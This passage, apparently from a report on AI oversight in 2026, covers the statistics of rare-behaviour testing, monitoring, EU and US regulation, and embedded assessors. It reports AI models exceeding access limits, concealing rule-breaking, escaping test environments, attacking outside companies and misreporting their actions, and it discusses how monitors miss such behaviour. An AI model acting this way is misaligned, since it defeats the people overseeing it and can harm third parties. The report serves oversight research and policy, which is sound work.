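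Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. The model got around limits on its access, exposed internal material and, in rare cases, tried to conceal what it had done. When one researcher asked it to end one test job, it shut down all the similar jobs that other users were running. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the training several times in response. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim.

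The review had missed the most concerning of these behaviours, which emerged only in monitored use. Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. The automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a large number of transcripts to see them.
2. Restricting access to a few people also restricted the variety of situations the model met.
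3. The 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

More time would help with the third problem. The second is a dilemma, because a test with enough people and variety to resemble internal use would expose the company to much the same risk. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot and more tests inside the software its agents use.

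### Rare behaviour in a small test

A short review can easily miss a rare behaviour, as the arithmetic behind the rule of three shows. If a model does something once in 100,000 interactions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 test runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 1%. Anthropic's figures cover a wide range of rates, and all except the first are upper limits.

| Rate | Behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
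|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Gaining more access than the task allowed, during training | 86% | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Trying to get around a restriction, in internal use | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | Breaking a rule and trying to conceal it, in internal testing | 1% | 300,000 |
| 0.0002% | Clear dishonesty, in internal use | 0.2% | 1.5 million |

These figures assume that the test runs resemble real work. Anthropic's test runs did not resemble it closely enough, because the incidents tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers. The chance of seeing the incidents in testing was therefore probably even lower than these figures.

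Before a model is put into use, only training provides enough evidence to show rare behaviour. Anthropic used an automated system to review several hundred thousand training transcripts, enough that a behaviour occurring in one in 100,000 would probably appear. Monitoring during training had shown behaviour loosely similar to the later incidents. Staff were concerned but could not tell whether the model would do the same in real use.

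Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that measured propensities separately from capabilities, so those assessments did not reveal the danger either. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A capability jump can make a model more dangerous even if its propensities improve. For example, if a new model crosses a boundary half as often per task, but staff trust it with four times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of incidents doubles. A more capable model can also do more damage in each incident.

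### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a general-purpose model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about the distances between points on a plane. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, it often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user. This persistence led to failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured.

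In one case, the model got out of its test environment after an hour of trying and published its results on a public site. Its user had told it to post them only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions to entrants were to publish them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but if the model had published a real secret, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

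In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together crossed a boundary. OpenAI's safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, which works better for an assistant that asks for approval every few minutes than for an agent that works for days.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which earlier models had done poorly. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it until the user has reviewed it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

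To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

Replay has an advantage over an invented scenario because the situation really occurred. But OpenAI acknowledges that the original behaviour may not recur, because of chance or imperfect reconstruction. If a model would repeat the behaviour in 30% of replays, one replay without it proves very little. The probability of never seeing it falls below 5% only after nine replays.

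The new tests also cover only failures that OpenAI has already seen. But OpenAI found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in real use, and most safety tests lack this kind of evidence.

### Harm during tests

In July, two incidents happened during hacking tests. At OpenAI, agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At AISI, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, although AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of resulting harm.

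Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's agents misbehaved most when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and tokens. Good elicitation creates the same conditions and also removes the safeguards. A thorough test can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model, and its results may be a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. AISI makes the second point about its own incident.

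AISI gave its agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it relied on a one-off evaluation of its own test procedure.

Both organisations changed how they test. Besides monitoring tests live, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is checking more carefully that each task has a permitted solution, because mistaken instructions had led some agents to conclude that their tasks had none. OpenAI isolated models under test more strictly and began monitoring their reasoning and tool use more closely.

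OpenAI (2026) also announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers. Besides the AISI incident, a configuration error at the security company Irregular had let OpenAI models reach a real website during a test that should have been isolated. The review covers requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, when a test must stop, and how testers report incidents.

Anthropic searched its past records for similar cases. It reviewed more than 141,000 hacking test runs and disclosed three incidents, all during tests with outside partners, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three incidents.

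### Models that OpenAI held back

Testing sometimes led developers to act before releasing a model. In early August, internal tests and expert assessments of an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability, for which its policy requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI promised to slow work on Astra until those safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first such commitment by a leading developer over hacking.

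On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI cited both the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident as reasons, so the pause cannot be credited to testing alone.

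According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. The incidents Anthropic disclosed that summer cast some doubt on this, although they happened in outsiders' test environments. By late September, according to 北京商报, Anthropic had itself paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

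OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful hacking. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the account of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting.

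On September 20, a research model reached a service outside its training environment. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, and decided never to restart the training run involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that the company had resumed frontier training only after strengthening its containment.

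The clearest success for pre-release testing also came in September. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more readily went beyond what the user had authorised (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

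A test can find a change like this if the behaviour is common. Suppose the rate of dishonest reports rises from 5% to 10%. In 1,000 runs of each model, testers would expect about 50 cases from the old one and 100 from the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If the rate doubles from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, the same number of runs will produce no cases from either model 97% of the time. The same kind of test could therefore stop GPT-6.1 Astra but miss the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview.

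Both Astra decisions also followed from bad results, which are stronger evidence than clean ones.

Shelving a model protects customers, but it comes late for some dangers. OpenAI's researchers had already run GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, and METR had argued in 2025 that theft and unintended actions could do harm during internal use, before any release.

### What monitored use adds and costs

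Monitored internal use gives a developer a large sample of real work while exposing relatively few people to the model. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 interactions and the developer needs two weeks to correct it. At 10,000 interactions a day inside the company, the behaviour would occur 1.4 times on average during those two weeks, compared with 1,400 times at ten million interactions a day after public release.

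The benefit depends on noticing the behaviour. If a monitor catches each harmful action independently with probability s, it takes an average of 1/s harmful actions to catch one. A monitor that catches 90% therefore misses very few before its first catch, while one that catches 10% makes its first catch on the tenth action on average.

Delay matters too, because an agent can act much faster than people can investigate. The last column of the table shows how many actions one agent, taking one action a minute, could take before anyone discovered the problem.

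| Incident in 2026 | Main activity began | Time until the organisation discovered it | Possible actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July 8 | 12 days | about 17,000 |
| AISI hacking test | July 25 | about 3 days | about 4,300 |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | under 20 minutes | fewer than 20 |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. AISI's staff stopped all the affected runs within an hour of the first alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring, which wasn't designed to watch the test.

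OpenAI's August rules set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something suspicious. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

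That decision is difficult because serious misbehaviour is rare. If ten of a million interactions were harmful, a monitor that caught 90% of the harmful ones and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who investigated an alarm would find a real problem less than 1% of the time.

A second, more careful monitor can reduce this burden. If it reviews only the flagged cases, keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones, about eight true alarms and ten false ones remain. However, the detection rate falls from 90% to 81% if the two monitors make independent errors. OpenAI also monitors in stages. Detectors that need little computing inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. The company estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much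 computing as running the monitored models.

A monitor can also interrupt too often, which removes much of the advantage of a model that can work alone for days. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model conservative, and has since adjusted them to stop fewer harmless sessions.

Fast detection is most useful for harm that people can undo, such as a cancelled test job that staff can restart. Developers need strong containment before the model starts work to prevent even one case of irreversible harm, such as a thief or an agent sending a copy of the weights elsewhere. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and its system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

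## What laws require after the first test, 2024–2028

In 2026, developers found some of their models' worst behaviour only after staff had begun to use them. A single legally required test before release would have missed it. Laws in the European Union and several US states already combine a first assessment with later duties, but they differ in what triggers another assessment.

| Rules | First check | Who does it | What leads to another check |
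|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | A substantial modification |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Before release | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | Evidence against the first judgement, or six months |
| California's SB 53 | By the time of release | The developer | A new or substantially modified model |
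| Illinois's SB 315 | From 2028 | An independent auditor | The passing of a year |
| US rules for medical AI with a change control plan | Before sale | The Food and Drug Administration | A significant change outside the plan |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Its "high-risk" category includes systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as many safety components of products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on data, risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

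According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers for most of the listed uses assess their own systems by a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body unless they have fully applied official standards, and medical devices and machinery follow the procedures in their own product laws. A company that buys hiring software therefore normally relies on the seller's own assessment.

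An assessed system needs "a new conformity assessment procedure in the event of a substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples, and says the modified system "should be considered to be a new AI system". If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

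Much therefore depends on how the provider wrote the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one, which noticeably changes the accuracy of the rankings. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated such upgrades. Providers can avoid some later assessments by writing the first one broadly, but a broad assessment protects the public only if the provider also tested the changes it allows.

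CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how early to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it under a plan that its assessment covered, so it isn't assessed again. Patients whose estimated risk has fallen now get looser alarm settings, although nobody has tested the alarm system with the new estimates. The alarm system's assessment remains valid because nobody has modified that system.

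The Act's rules on monitoring after sale cover part of this problem. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies. If it doesn't, the provider must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. These duties apply even if nobody changes the system, whereas a new conformity assessment is required only after a modification. That matters in cases like the PHP flaws, where only the attackers' methods had changed.

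Providers do not have to follow the high-risk rules yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. In June, CERRE noted that the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

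### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models wrote, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had expected 5 to 15 companies to face the strictest rules. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

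Developers can show that they comply by using that code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that companies that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Signatories promise a full risk assessment before release and lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each company chooses its trigger points and must justify them. The points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the compute used for each answer, or the tools the model can use.

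The company also sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If the company later has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the explanation "has been materially undermined", it must assess the model again and update the report. The Code's examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing for each answer, if they materially change what the model can or tends to do
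- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss, including one that involved a similar model
- a much better test method, or evidence that the old tests do not reflect real use.

Under the last of these, a test result can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. For example, the AI Security Institute found that hacking agents could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. That would be a plausible reason to update a report based on tests with the usual number.

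A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. In other cases the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time", which is open to dispute when an ability doubles every few months.

A company must also update its report on its most capable models "at least every six months". A model is exempt if its capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To use the first exemption honestly, a company needs recent evidence that nothing has changed, so the six-month rule depends on the lighter tests in between.

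In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) words these duties more loosely than the Code does. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and will not consider one necessary if capabilities "have not materially changed", but the Code's exception does not include the word "materially". OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, whereas the Code makes these tests a continuing duty. The framework is a public summary, and the full version, which signatories must give the AI Office, could be stricter.

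The "similarly safe or safer" exception has a weakness when tests are saturated. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. If both models solve every task, the new model meets this condition even if it is far more capable. The Code also requires that the company not know of any difference likely to raise the risk materially, and that it leave a wide margin for measurement error. A company that chose harder benchmarks would have a much better basis for using the exception.

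Samwald and colleagues included many lessons from elicitation research in the Code's requirements for test quality. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out abilities as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. The company's safety margin must allow for poor elicitation and for gains made after the assessment. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some outside testers told Axios in 2026 that they got only days.

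Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. After release, companies must normally give independent researchers free access to their most capable model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies generally cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

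Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that enforcement for models already on the market starts a year later, in 2027. The Commission can therefore test a new model itself when it doubts a report, which it could not do when the Code appeared.

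### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played in it. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this law and the EU's requirement for a public summary.

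New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will also have to publish safety frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The three sets of rules that cover incidents set quite different deadlines:

| Rules | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
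| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the reporting period runs from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the five-day limit applied to such a case and OpenAI had no earlier grounds for suspicion, the report would be due 17 days after the attack began. Better monitoring would have shortened that time more than a stricter deadline would.

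Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The audits let outsiders check each year whether a company has kept its promises. They can only partly replace new tests of the models, because a company could pass by following every step of a weak framework. An ability that doubles every four months would also grow eightfold between audits.

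### Permission that can change

Medical regulators have for years dealt with software that its makers want to keep improving. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires another submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

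In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan for future changes to AI software have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 90% of strokes in a set of scans kept out of training, with no more false alarms than before. The maker could release a version that met both requirements to hospitals, but it would need to go back to the FDA if it wanted the program to detect tumours as well.

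The regulator thus approves a procedure for changing the product as well as the product itself. The AI Act's exception for predetermined changes works similarly. Such a plan suits improvements the maker can describe in advance. A plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model that might gain an ability nobody had thought to test, unless the plan also required a broad search for new abilities before each update.

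A regulator could also keep the approved product the same and change how closely it is supervised. Suppose it let an AI move in three stages towards prescribing acne creams on its own. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

By the rule of three, if the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. Limiting the AI to mild treatments would therefore improve safety as much as the checks do.

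The evidence from those 500 patients would apply only to the system that treated them. If its maker replaced the model, the count would have to start again to give the same assurance. A small weekly sample could be slow to reveal a problem. If the error rate rose to 2% and a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of seeing at least one error would be 33% in the first week and 80% within four weeks.

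### Continuous auditing starts with a baseline

The European standards organisation ETSI published a method in January 2026 for checking AI systems almost constantly. Its name is Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment, or CABCA. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, explains how it works:

1. The organisation collects all the requirements that the system must meet, from laws, standards and its own policies.
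2. It turns them into measurements with thresholds that software can check.
3. The software repeatedly gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds, updates the system's status and follows up on problems.

A company can use the results for its own assessment or have an outside body review them. A certification body can also use them to maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or revokes as the evidence changes.

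ETSI criticises periodic audits for giving only a "snapshot of compliance at a particular moment". However, CABCA begins with a formal review in which the people relying on the audit approve the measurements and thresholds. They repeat this review only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. Any outside auditor who takes part must verify or accept the same choices. Brown concludes that continuous auditing moves the one-off judgement from the AI system to the software that monitors it.

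Brown's company sells independent audits, so Brown has an interest in this conclusion, but it follows from the standard's own rules. A monitor cannot establish that its designers chose the right things to measure. Suppose a company checks every hour that its model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. If the model learns to break into computer networks, and no request in the set concerns hacking, the system's status will stay the same. None of the company's thousands of new measurements would provide evidence about the new danger. A capability jump is therefore a reason to review what is measured, even if every threshold is still met.

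### Gaps in the rules

Internal use remains the largest gap. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unclear where this exemption ends when developers test new versions on users. The Code covers development, requiring lighter tests and a promise from developers to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It requires a full assessment only by the time of release. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

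OpenAI's framework applies its assessments of risks from models that get around oversight to models released outside the company, and only "in some cases internally". California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are not automatically public, and they depend on the developer's own assessments.

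The rules deal unevenly with gains from new scaffolds. CERRE suggests that agent software, added tools and even new system prompts (standing instructions to a model) could count as changes that affect a high-risk system's compliance. But a general-purpose system usually has no earlier conformity assessment to compare the changed system with. If such a system gained the ability to plan and use tools, it might start ranking job applicants for an employer that had never set it up for that purpose. CERRE thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose fits this case poorly because it assumes that somebody chose the new use.

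The Code handles the same problem better because it can require a developer to update its report when new tools or better test methods appear. But the developer first has to learn that an outsider has built a better scaffold. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, which would reveal an open-source scaffold but not one that criminals keep to themselves.

Regulators also depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own models. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a regulator that relies on one round faces the same uncertainty. The Code requires each Model Report to include at least five random samples from every relevant evaluation. If 1% of the records showed a serious problem, five samples would have only a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 300 the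 chance would be 95%.

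## Standing assessors and certificates that expire, 2026

A regulator who sees only a developer's own test records cannot tell how hard the developer looked for dangerous abilities. Outside experts with access to confidential information could check, and their conclusions could expire when circumstances change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a system in January. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how its leaders make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

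### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier developers |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
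| 3 | The same with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit's level is separate from its verdict. A level 1 audit can end in a very favourable verdict, but the verdict still depends largely on what the company told the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and software and users change their habits. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would study things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. They would review major changes and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor things that change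 daily, such as how a model responds to requests.

When certificates expire automatically, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which has to show that its system is still safe. People go on relying on a permanent certificate until somebody shows that the system has become dangerous.

### Four activities that keep a judgement current

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, separates four activities that all pass for continuous evaluation.

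| Activity | When it happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or a permission reaches its end date | Whether both are still current |
| Monitoring | From constantly to monthly | Whether a measurement has crossed a preset limit |
| Scheduled challenge | From monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors still work when someone deliberately tests them |
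| Reassessment after an event | After a change, an incident or a crossed limit | Whether particular evidence still holds |

Monitoring alone does not show that a safeguard works. An alarm may have been silent for six months because nothing went wrong or because it is broken. Assessors can find out by challenging the safeguard, for example by sending a forbidden command to see whether the system blocks it.

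Running every test again after every change would cost too much. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory that testers used, and a note of how strongly the result depends on each. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence:

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
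|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A major change to the model would therefore invalidate a test of its hacking ability but not a test of the server room locks. The scheme works only if the developer lists the right dependencies, and a capability jump is likely to expose a missing one. Testers who checked a sandbox might record the version of the sandbox software but not how good the model inside it was at hacking. If a model much better at hacking replaced that one, the records would still show the sandbox test as valid.

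Srivastava also wants developers to set the acceptable failure rate before they test. In an invented example, a customer service agent must not pay refunds above a limit, and the acceptable failure rate is 10%. None of 25 forced attempts succeeds, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the safety claim counts as unresolved. With no successes in 60 attempts, the upper bound falls to 6% and the claim stands. An unresolved claim about a serious harm blocks full deployment, even if nobody has seen a failure.

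The method is a detailed proposal by one independent researcher, Srivastava. The proposal lists seven untested hypotheses about the method's benefits, including that teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost.

### Assessors inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine if they can only send prompts to a model.

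For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop.

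METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, independently of any model release. Its conclusion about companies covers one month, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially over the following months.

METR was candid about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned the removals only when it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such choices.

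An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Staff from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October, METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

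Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommended in September that developers make such access continuous. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. At an AI company, assessors would start with three subjects:

- whether monitors cover the important activity of internal agents, and whether staff respond properly to alarms
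- what restrictions apply to those agents, and whether the agents can get around them
- whether models behave as intended throughout training and use.

Assessors would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing a request. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if nobody else resolved them.

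These precedents support on-site inspection in general, but nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have a legal right of entry, whereas AI assessors currently depend on an invitation. A reactor also does not develop new abilities between inspections. Nuclear inspectors can largely compare a plant with settled standards, but AI assessors also have to find out what the models can do.

### OpenAI's first four assessors

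In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI must approve in advance which employees it can talk to freely |
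| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, the largest time commitment with published details. Transluce's work lasted six weeks, beginning in early December.

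This access falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter employees who have something worrying to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

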